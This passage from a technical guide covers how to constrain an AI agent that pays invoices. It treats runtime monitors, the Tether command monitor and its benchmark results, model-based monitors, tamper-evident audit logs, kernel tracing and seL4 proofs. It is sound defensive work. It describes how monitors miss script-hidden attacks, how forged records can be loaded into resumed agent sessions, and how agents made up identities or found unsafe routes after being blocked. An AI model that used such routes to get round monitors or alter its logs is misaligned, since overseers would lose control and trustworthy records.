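| No invoice receives two payments | The set of paid invoices, P | i is not in P |
| No payment goes out within 48 hours of a change to the supplier's bank details | Time of the last change, c | now − c ≥ 48 hours |

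The kernel checks the per-payment limit against each payment on its own, so this limit can't stop a thief who splits a large sum into small ones. Six payments of £900 would all pass, although they total £5,400. To enforce the daily limit, the kernel has to store the total paid so far that day. After five of these payments the total is £4,500, and the kernel refuses the sixth because it would exceed the daily limit.

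### Proving that a limit holds

Trying out a rule shows only that it worked on the requests somebody tried. A proof by induction covers every possible sequence of requests. For the daily limit, it goes like this:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** At midnight T = 0, which is at most 5,000.
2. **Every permitted step preserves it.** Assume that T ≤ 5,000 before a request. If the kernel refuses the request, T stays the same. If the kernel allows it, T becomes T + a, which the test has just confirmed is at most 5,000.

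So T never exceeds 5,000, however many requests Payer makes and whatever its reasons. The proof still works if an attacker controls Payer completely.

The guarantee depends on T matching the money that has actually left. If the kernel accepted negative amounts, Payer could request a payment of −£3,000 and make room for another £3,000. T would stay below 5,000 but would no longer match the money that had left. The proof also has to cover every other action that changes T, such as a correction by staff. When requests overlap, the kernel must check and update T in a single step, as it does when it reserves tokens.

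The rule against paying an invoice twice shows why the match matters. Suppose invoice 118 has received one payment but is missing from P. The invariant still holds, but the test would allow a second payment, which would break it. The induction works only with a stronger invariant: no invoice has received two payments, and every invoice that has received one is in P. The kernel keeps the second condition true through a crash by recording each decision before it contacts the bank.

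In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) use an invariant of this form to prove that monitors work in general. Their invariant is that the monitor's record matches the actions it has let through and that those actions obey the policy.

A correct proof can still be about the wrong condition. Payer could send £5,000 just before midnight and another £5,000 just after, without breaking a limit that applies to calendar days. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the kernel would have to store the time and amount of each recent payment.

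### Promises a monitor can't keep

All four invariants in the table are safety properties, meaning that each forbids something bad from ever happening. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps.

- The monitor sees one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. (Non-interference already fails here, because it compares runs.)
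- The monitor can't see the future, and the run might end at any moment. It therefore can't let a run enter a forbidden state in the hope that later actions will put things right.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after some finite number of steps, so there must be a definite point at which the run went wrong.

"Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" has no point at which it has definitely been broken. If Hartley's invoice is still unpaid after a year, Payer could pay it the next day. Stopping Payer wouldn't get the invoice paid either. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still stop without delivering it.

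With a deadline, a requirement such as "every approved invoice gets paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. A halting monitor still can't enforce it, since it can stop Payer but can't stop time from passing. The best the kernel can do is alert staff before the deadline, say on day 25.

Schneider's analysis also implies that a stricter monitor never breaks a safety property. For example, a kernel that refuses every request satisfies all four invariants in the table. The company therefore also needs evidence that the system is useful, such as a list of ordinary invoices that the kernel must let through.

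### Holding back and adding actions

A kernel can do more than halt a component. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can also suppress an action, insert one of their own, or do both, and they call the last kind edit automata. They require that everything such a monitor outputs obey the policy, and that the monitor not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it.

Their main example is a market in which buyers must pay for the apples they take. The invoice system has a similar rule if every payment must have a matching entry in the accounts. Whichever comes first breaks the rule until the other arrives, so a halting monitor would have to refuse both. An edit automaton instead holds the payment until Ledger writer submits the entry, then releases the two together, so no payment goes out without an entry.

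Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on a single run, provided the run eventually ends. The automaton holds back the program's actions until the run so far is acceptable. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extended the analysis to programs that run forever. For these programs, the method works if the rule ensures that an acceptable run keeps reaching points where the run so far is acceptable. It fails for "every file that a program opens must eventually be closed" if the program always has at least one file open, because the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding.

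An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually run an audit, but it does not make the program run the audit. It withholds all of the program's actions until the audit takes place, so if the program never runs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

The extra power comes entirely from being able to delay or rearrange actions. Ligatti and colleagues showed that the four kinds of monitor enforce the same rules, namely safety properties, when a monitor must pass on each acceptable action at once and a program may attempt any sequence of actions. A monitor also can't delay an action when the component needs a reply to it from outside. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the answer and then decide whether to send it. If Ledger writer needs the bank's reference number for its entry, the kernel can't hold the payment until the entry exists.

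For the invoice system, insertion is the easier solution. The kernel already has the supplier, the invoice number and the amount, so it can write a basic entry itself with each payment. The ledger writer can add the reference number later.

### How Tether checks a command

The kernel can read the amount from a payment request, but it may learn almost nothing about a shell command's effects from the command's text, and running the command to find out may cause the damage the check is meant to prevent.

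*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that runs each command on a disposable copy first. Google DeepMind and Google developed the monitor with two universities.

1. **Trial run.** Tether runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
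2. **Inference.** Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading a file, copying one, uploading one or gaining administrator rights. When it can't determine exactly what happened, it assumes the worst. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the script wrote something unrelated.
3. **Check.** Tether tests each action against its policy and its stored state. The state consists of labels on files, a label for everything the agent has read, and the agent's current privileges.
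4. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

For example, an agent might upload `report.txt` to an outside website, copy a confidential inventory over the report, and then run the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now carries the inventory's label.

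Network requests fit this scheme less well than files do. The proxy checks each request against the actions so far, then forwards or drops it. Tether can't take back a forwarded request, even if the same command later breaks a rule.

The policy in the experiments had 24 rules: seven on the flow of data between files, six on system files, ten on the network and one on administrator rights. A refusal by any rule is final, so nobody can accidentally cancel one by adding a more permissive rule. But 24 rules with long lists of exceptions are hard to judge by reading. Sistla and colleagues therefore proved seven invariants about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof:

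- Secret data never enters the agent's context.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data reaches only the local network and the application's own services.
- Nothing goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of allowed hosts, the agent contacts only those, the local network and the application's services.
- Protected system files never change, apart from listed exceptions.
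- After the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't change any protected file except caches.
- After seeing such data, it can't gain administrator rights either.

The proofs use induction, as for the daily limit. For example, one rule is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Labels run from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and the context's label, C, starts at sensitive or below. Only two of the 11 actions, reading a file and receiving data from the network, can raise C. Each changes C to C ⊔ ℓ, the higher of C and the source's label ℓ. The policy allows these actions only if ℓ is at most sensitive, so if C is at most sensitive before an action, it still is afterwards, and it never reaches secret. The full proof also follows labels through copying, to rule out a secret arriving through a mislabelled file.

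A language model helped find the proofs. This is much safer than having a model judge the agent's commands, because Lean rejects any invalid proof.

The proofs cover the 11 abstract actions, not Linux itself. If Tether misses an unusual way of copying a file, the copy will have the wrong label and the invariants may fail in practice. The code that interprets system calls is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Sistla and colleagues used automated and adversarial tests to look for gaps in it.

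### What happened on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmful runs, a coding agent pursued a malicious side task as well as its ordinary work. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews the agent's actions. Auto Mode used Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

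| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With the policy, Auto Mode blocked fewer benign runs than Tether did, but it missed 37 harmful ones. It was inconsistent about hosts that weren't on the allowed list. In both versions, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which the command line doesn't reveal, and could give different verdicts on the same run.

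Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, often while the agent was installing software. Another seven came from contact with hosts the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct. The other 17 came from broad searches, such as `grep -r` over the whole disk, which open every file, including secret ones. Tether can't determine from system calls whether the agent used what it opened.

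The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can trace. The researchers excluded runs they couldn't replay and runs that used background processes, databases or other features Tether doesn't yet model. They also developed the policy by repeatedly testing and adjusting it on benchmark runs, so it might do worse on unfamiliar work. Both choices favour Tether in the comparison with Auto Mode.

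28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs required a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can supply. For instance, an agent might put a malicious change in a source file it has permission to edit, and the system calls would look the same as for an honest change. Banning all background processes and database access would let Tether intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, but the ban would block harmless uses along with harmful ones.

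### False blocks when attacks are rare

Roughly one run in six was harmful in the benchmarks, but the share should be far smaller in ordinary use. If it is 1 in 10,000 and Tether performs as it did in the tests, then in 10,000 runs Tether would block the one harmful run and about 470 (4.7%) of the 9,999 harmless ones.

More generally, let p be the share of runs that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor blocks, and f the share of benign runs that it blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

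pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Here that comes to about 0.2%. For half of the blocks to be correct, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. A model-based monitor has the same problem. Auto Mode with Tether's policy would produce about 390 false blocks for each harmful run it stopped.

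False positives undermine an alarm more than a refusal, because an alarm is useless if nobody believes it, while a refusal stops the harmful run even if nobody investigates. But if people can override refusals, then after hundreds of false ones they will probably override the true one too.

Some false blocks are also easy to eliminate. If staff accept that the 57 refusals over protected files and undeclared hosts were correct, the remaining 17 give a false-block rate of 1.1%, or about 107 false blocks for each true one. Most of the invoice system's tests have an even lower rate because they check something exact, such as whether a payment exceeds the daily limit. False blocks come mainly from rules that approximate something the kernel can't measure, such as whether an agent used a file.

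### Who writes the invariants

The people who know what must never happen usually can't write it as code. In the invoice company, the finance staff know that a change of bank details is a warning sign, but a developer has to choose the 48 hours, decide what counts as a change and find where the system stores it.

Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any deep inside the system. Rules that refer to earlier events also depend on records of those events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes more precise policies in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and timing, but warns that an attacker may be able to write to the records these policies use. If Reader could alter the time of the last bank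 change, the 48-hour rule would give no protection.

Language models can write a first draft of the rules from a company's existing documents. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model generate rules and another criticise them. The results covered much more of the source text than earlier handwritten rules, but that doesn't mean they were correct.

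Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested how reliably a model could turn 372 written access rules into code. With a single prompt, it produced working code for 15.3% of them. Breaking each rule into parts, checking the parts against a list of valid terms and testing the result raised this to 50.3%. These figures somewhat understate how often the code worked, because code also failed if it broke style rules. But many of the errors mattered. With a single prompt, the model got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong, often by writing code that prohibited nothing.

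The faulty code often runs without errors. A model may drop a condition such as "for their own team", or turn "the assigned nurse" into "any nurse". In the invoice system, the equivalent mistake would be turning "Payer may pay the supplier named on the invoice" into "Payer may pay suppliers". Nobody would notice, because every legitimate payment would still go through.

One way to find such errors is to have a model translate the code back into a sentence and compare it with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this method caught 109 of 120 rules that the researchers had deliberately made too broad and flagged only 2.3% of the correct ones. No method can fully confirm that the code matches the original sentence, because the sentence may be ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the text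 and the code should agree on every decision the system could face, but concedes that nobody can check this directly.

Staff probably can't review 24 rules full of exceptions, but they can review seven sentences stating the invariants and use Lean to prove that the rules obey them. A model can then write the rules without being trusted. Staff should still have final approval of the invariants, because Lean can prove that rules obey a mistaken daily limit of £50,000 as easily as the intended £5,000.

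### Adding a model that reads the content

Suppose a listed supplier sends an invoice for £900 of "consultancy" that matches a purchase order, but the attached timesheet describes work for a different company. The invoice passes every check in the table. A person who read the timesheet would notice the problem, and a language model might too.

When a model doesn't do the checking, a tired person often does. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that its model-based monitor matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in these results, but if people approve nearly everything, a model doesn't have to be very good to improve on them.

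The argument against adding a model is that it can be fooled. Li and colleagues pointed out that such monitors read text that the agent controls. In Tether's tests, the model missed 8.4% of the harmful runs, even though there was no sign that those agents were trying to persuade it. The tests also covered only runs that Tether could trace, so they don't show how well a model does on runs that require judging content, which are the main reason to add one.

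These weaknesses matter much less if the model can only refuse requests. The kernel would apply its fixed tests first, then send the requests that pass to the model. A refusal only removes possible runs of the system, which by Schneider's result can't break a safety property, so every invariant that held without the model still holds with it. An attacker who gets the model to accept every request is still limited by the fixed tests. If the model could approve exceptions to those tests, the proofs would no longer apply.

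The drawback is more refusals. Tether and Auto Mode with Tether's policy would together have blocked between 4.7% and 8.1% of the benign runs, depending on how many runs both blocked. Refusals can also lead agents to look for workarounds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which agents made up user identities to get past a check, or found another unsafe route after a monitor had blocked the direct one. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in one case fixed checks helped agents complete more tasks, because the blocked actions would have corrupted data that the agents needed later.

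In the invoice system, the model could compare each invoice and its attachments with the purchase order and hold any payment that looks wrong until staff check it. It would need no tools or bank access, so a wrong answer could delay a payment to Hartley by a day but could not send the money anywhere else.

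## Keeping an audit log that components cannot alter

Suppose Hartley phones to say invoice 118 is still unpaid, although the accounts show a payment of £1,200. Staff need to know whether Payer made the request, what the kernel decided and how the bank replied. They can't rely on the components' own reports, so the kernel keeps a log.

### What an entry contains

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4117, at 10:42:07 by the kernel's clock |
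| Caller | Payer, as identified by the system |
| Request | Pay Hartley £1,200 against invoice 118 |
| Scope in force | Version 23 of the access matrix, payment token 881 |
| Decision | Allowed, with £3,400 already paid that day |
| Inputs | Payment order 552, which Planner wrote after reading invoice 118 |
| Effect (in a second entry) | The bank accepted the payment at 10:42:09 |

The kernel records the decision before it contacts the bank, so that a crash can't leave a payment unrecorded. Once the bank replies, the kernel records the effect in a second entry. An effect without a decision points to a fault in the kernel. If the kernel can't write to the log, it refuses the request, as it would after any other failure.

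The inputs field is the hardest to fill in. As with labels, the kernel has to include everything Planner had read in that conversation, and it has to compile this list from its own records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which one planted line defeated a simple check on where data came from, in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool's reply to the call that produced it solved the problem.

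*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also measures how much such fields help, using 120 faulty runs and 120 normal ones. A log containing only tool calls revealed 16.7% of the violations, while full records revealed 98.3% and, equally often, identified the step that caused the failure. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the records identified that step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. The researchers designed both the faults and the record format, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use.

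*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents that also records the version of the agent's code and tools. It records any human approval too, including the prompt the approver saw, preferably with a digital signature tied to that one action. The system leaves out the model's reasoning, which varies between providers, may be private and may be under a contract that forbids logging it.

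An accurate log entry can still mislead. If Reader misreads £1,200 as £1,900, the log correctly shows that Reader submitted £1,900. Each entry should therefore identify the source of any statement it records, so that nobody mistakes "Payer reported success" for "the bank accepted the payment".

### Agents that can rewrite their own records

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, which doubles as their audit log. Li and colleagues tested whether the agents could change it. In bypass mode, scripted commands rewrote the transcript under both Claude Code and Codex CLI. Gemini CLI blocked them, but only because it filters a certain kind of shell command, and it does not protect the file itself.

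The researchers also put a forged record into saved sessions. When the session resumed, each of the three agents loaded the forgery into the model's input as a user message in all eight of its runs. The agents ignored records in the wrong format but didn't check where a record came from. The experiment didn't measure whether a model would obey the forged message. But anyone who can edit a saved session can speak to the agent as its user, which is a stronger position than hiding instructions in a web page.

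In the invoice system, the kernel should keep the log under its own user account, in a folder that no component can open. If a component has to resume an interrupted job, the kernel should supply the history from its own records.

### Hash chains

File permissions don't protect the log from an attacker who takes over the machine, or from a dishonest administrator. A hash chain can make their changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

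hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two together. For illustration, take a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment in pounds and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from zero. An attacker then changes entry 2 from £1,050 to £50:

| Entry | Payment | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hartley, £1,200 | 203 | 203 |
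| 2 | Marsh, £1,050 | 364 | 361 |
| 3 | Printer, £300 | 617 | 524 |
| 4 | Electricity, £640 | 824 | 932 |

If the attacker changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 361, but the log still has 364. If the attacker corrects that hash too, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, the attacker has to replace every later hash, so that the log ends in 932. The forged log is consistent, and only someone who has kept a copy of the original final hash, 824, can detect the change.

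(The toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing £1,050 to £53 would leave the hash at 364. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The kernel must also write each entry in one fixed format, because "1200" and "1200.0" have different hashes.)

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the attacker removes entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 203 and 364, are both correct. The shortened log looks just like the real log did an hour earlier. To detect the deletion, staff need an outside copy of the latest entry number and hash, in this case 4 and 824. The kernel could send one every hour to the company's accountant, or to storage that allows each record to be written only once. Entries made since the last copy remain unprotected.

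Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Their hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, detected the changes at nine positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Storing hashes for each batch of entries also detected changes to the last entry. Neither method detected a fork, in which the operator gives two parties different versions of the log, because each version is consistent by itself. Comparing the versions with a published hash revealed every fork.

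### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single entry. To prove to Hartley that the log contains the payment for invoice 118, the company would have to show Hartley every later entry, including the one with Marsh's price.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the kernel calculates

p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d), root = H(p ‖ q).

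To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the company gives Hartley the entry together with b and q. Hartley calculates a from the entry, then p and the root, and compares the result with a root the company has already published. This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million entries. The kernel should include a random number in each entry. Otherwise Hartley could test likely prices for Marsh's entry against b.

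A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the accountant has the root of the first four entries, and the log now has eight. The kernel supplies r, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the accountant checks that H(old root ‖ r) equals the new root. If it does, the first four entries are unchanged. When the old log's length isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes.

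Agent Flight Recorder combines both structures. It chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of, say, 100, and then chains the batches. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the system publishes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

so a missing batch breaks the chain. It publishes these values on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, although fees fluctuate. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, and the invoice system needs no more than that.

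### Keys that the logger overwrites

Another defence uses secret keys that exist only briefly. The logger attaches to each entry a message authentication code, or tag, which nobody can calculate without the key. It then destroys the key. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, use this method in a system called Nitro:

1. Before logging starts, an auditor and the machine share a secret key and a secret state.
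2. For each entry, the logger calculates a tag with the current key and combines it with a running tag for the whole log.
3. It immediately derives a new key and state from the old state with a one-way function, and overwrites the old ones.
4. The auditor later repeats these steps from the beginning and compares the final running tags.

An attacker who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101. With it, the attacker can forge that entry and all later ones, but can't compute the earlier keys from it, so any change to the first 100 entries will show up in the audit. Cryptographers call this forward security.

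The running tag also reveals if the log has been shortened, unless the attacker can find the tag that matched the log at its shorter length. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored old tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an attacker could cut the log back and reuse one of them. Nitro saves tags only occasionally and encrypts them. If the final tag doesn't match, the auditor can use the saved tags to help determine which entries are still intact.

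Nitro logs the system calls made by programs on a Linux machine. It is designed to stop an attacker who starts without administrator rights, gains them, and then tries to erase the traces this left in the log. Some earlier loggers queued entries and processed them later, which gave the attacker time to alter the queue. Nitro signs each entry immediately, inside the operating-system kernel. Zhao and colleagues assume that signing finishes before the attacker gains control, that nobody can recover an overwritten key, and that the attacker can't read the secrets beforehand.

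Signing every system call is demanding, and an overloaded logger drops entries. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests, 30 times each:

| System | Signs entries? | Entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's signing method added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

Nitro claims in its abstract that it performed 10 to 25 times better under stress and 2 to 10 times better in everyday use. Those gains are mainly over QuickLog2, since Nitro's overhead was comparable to eAudit's or somewhat lower. Much of the improvement came from giving each processor core its own key and shrinking log entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit tool.

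Even a 2% loss could matter if an attacker can flood the logger at the right moment. The invoice system's kernel handles far fewer events, so it can wait for each entry to reach the disk and refuse requests it cannot log in time.

All these methods reveal tampering with a log but do not prevent it. An attacker who controls the machine can still delete the whole log. The auditor will know that it is missing, but can recover its contents only from a copy kept elsewhere.

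### Activity that never reaches the kernel

If Payer reaches the bank by a route that nobody remembered to block, the kernel's log will not record the payment, and every hash will still be correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which can detect a missing batch but not an event that nobody recorded.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by tracking an agent's activity through Linux. Its monitor uses eBPF to mark the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules. A new process inherits its parent's mark. A marked process marks any file it writes. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

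In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and another command renamed it. An unrelated program later read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, had no record of the later steps. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. The test used a single prepared scenario, so it doesn't show how much Agent-Warden would miss in ordinary use.

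| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Requests, rule checks, approvals and results | Processes starting and ending, and files read, written and renamed |
| Misses | Anything that bypasses the recorder | The purpose of an action, memory-mapped files and `io_uring` |
| Protects its records with | Hash chain, Merkle trees and published hashes | No tamper-evidence described |
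| Measured cost | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | 0.2–3.5% longer running time |

The two complement each other. In the invoice system, something like Agent-Warden could record which files the PDF converter opened, and the kernel could add those records to its own hash chain. The results would need careful interpretation, because the fourth rule marks a parent even if it never used the child's output. Agent-Warden also keeps its file marks in memory, so a reboot erases them.

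Lim, Stelea and colleagues explain in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* that a monitor which intercepts system calls may record a different action from the one Linux then performs. For example, a program might change a filename in memory after the monitor has read it. They log at Linux's security hooks instead, where the relevant data can't change during the check.

### The log as a surveillance risk

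The kernel's log brings together information that the scopes keep apart, such as invoices, payments, notes and staff approvals. Anyone who can read the whole log can build the kind of profile that read limits are meant to prevent.

The log should contain as little readable text as possible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes and putting any full text in a separate store with restricted access. An ordinary hash would not hide a UK bank account number, which has only eight digits, because a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and look for a match. With a keyed hash, this search requires the secret key. The log still shows when two entries involve the same account, which helps investigators but also reveals patterns of account use to anyone who can read the log.

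Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the full text of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and remain unable to read the others. But the system derives these keys from a single batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch.

Encryption also lets the company erase an entry without breaking the hash chain, by destroying the key and leaving the unreadable text and its hash in place. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one event's key isn't enough, because the system can derive it again. The invoice system could instead give each entry a random key and keep the keys in a separate file. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this kind of erasure may not always satisfy data protection law.

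No component should be able to read the log. Access would expose private data and create a new path for influence, because Reader could put hostile text in a request and Planner might later read it in the log. Staff who investigate problems could see the decisions and amounts, and ask a second person for the keys to particular entries. The kernel should log that access too.

How long to keep data depends on the log field. The company might keep decisions and hashes for as long as it keeps its accounts, and full text for 90 days unless an investigation is open. But to trace a note in memory back to its source, the company has to keep the source text for as long as the note exists, which is another reason to delete old notes.

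### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

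In the text adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act also require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties start on the same two dates.

Legal 500's list of uses doesn't include paying suppliers' invoices, so the invoice system probably falls outside these rules. If the company used a similar system to screen job applicants, it would have to comply, and 90 days would be too short. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

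*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging only technical events doesn't satisfy the article when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. For example, a log entry that Dana approved a payment doesn't show whether she looked at the invoice. The kernel could record whether she opened it, but that would mean monitoring her more closely.

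### Making use of the log

A log prevents nothing if nobody reads it. A perfect record of every message would not, by itself, have stopped the two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days.

Software can do much of the log review. Each morning, a short program on another computer could check the hash chain against the accountant's copy and compare the logged payments with the bank statement. The bank comparison can reveal a payment that bypassed the kernel, which the hash check cannot. Some events, such as an attempt to pay an unlisted supplier, should alert staff immediately.

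Searching a log by separate fields is much more precise than searching its text. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and searched for the rule check related to it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant entry. They chose the queries themselves and compared their system only with a plain log, so its advantage over a good commercial tool is unknown.

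A language model could help by looking for unusual patterns in the log. As with other model-based monitors, it is safer not to show the model text written by components. It could receive only fields such as the caller, the amount and the decision, and report to staff without power to change the log or the kernel's rules.

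## Testing and proving that the kernel holds

The log can show a bad payment only after the kernel has allowed it. Before the company connects the kernel to its bank account, it needs evidence that the kernel will refuse such payments. A mathematical proof can supply some of this evidence, and tests have to supply the rest.

### What the seL4 proofs state

The best-known proof of this kind is about seL4, the capability microkernel. Its developers wrote a specification of what each call to seL4 should do, then proved that the C code follows it. If C is the code and A is the specification, they proved for every starting state s and every sequence of events e that

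runs(C, s, e) ⊆ runs(A, s, e).

The code therefore never does anything the specification rules out, a property called functional correctness. This excludes whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows, but the specification itself might still allow something insecure. Two more proofs deal with that possibility. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, report the effort behind each proof for the 8,830 lines of C in the microkernel:

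| Proof | What it states | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The code does only what the specification allows | About 25 person-years |
| Integrity | A program changes only what its capabilities entitle it to change | 10 person-months |
| Information flow | Programs kept apart learn about each other only through permitted channels | 51 person-months |

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the first proof, about 20 person-years, and puts its length at 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. The other two proofs took much less work because the researchers worked with the specification, which is far simpler than the code, and relied on the first proof to extend the results to the code.

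The information-flow proof establishes a form of non-interference. Attempting it revealed several leaks, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so one program could learn whether another still held a capability to the same object by deleting its own and observing what happened. Murray and colleagues left the code unchanged but required whoever sets up the system to put a spare copy of each shared capability where no program can reach it, and they proved that this closes the leak.

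### What the proofs assume

A proof is only as good as its assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones:

- **Hardware.** The processor and its caches work as the mathematical model says they do. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, which the proofs don't cover, are also correct.
- **Start-up.** About 1,200 lines of code bring the machine into a correct starting state before the proofs begin to apply.
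- **Devices.** No disk or network card writes to memory directly and overwrites seL4. If a device can do this, somebody has to verify its driver as well.
- **Timing.** The information-flow proof covers data that programs can read from memory and registers, but not what they can infer from how long things take.

The compiler used to be on this list, but according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, further proofs now cover the compiled program on two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. Coverage varies by configuration, so a builder has to check which proofs apply to the exact version and processor in use.

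The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same period, people found defects, some of them serious, in every class of code that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program with certain capabilities crash the whole system on some 32-bit ARM processors. The flaw affected verified configurations too, because it was in the cache-maintenance code, which the proofs assume works. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the next release fixed more problems outside the proofs, including several that Anthropic had reported.

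This record is good evidence that proof works. Testers can also use it to decide where to look, since the remaining flaws are likely to be in the few thousand lines of code and the hardware that the proofs assume to be correct.

### A proven kernel with a badly chosen scope

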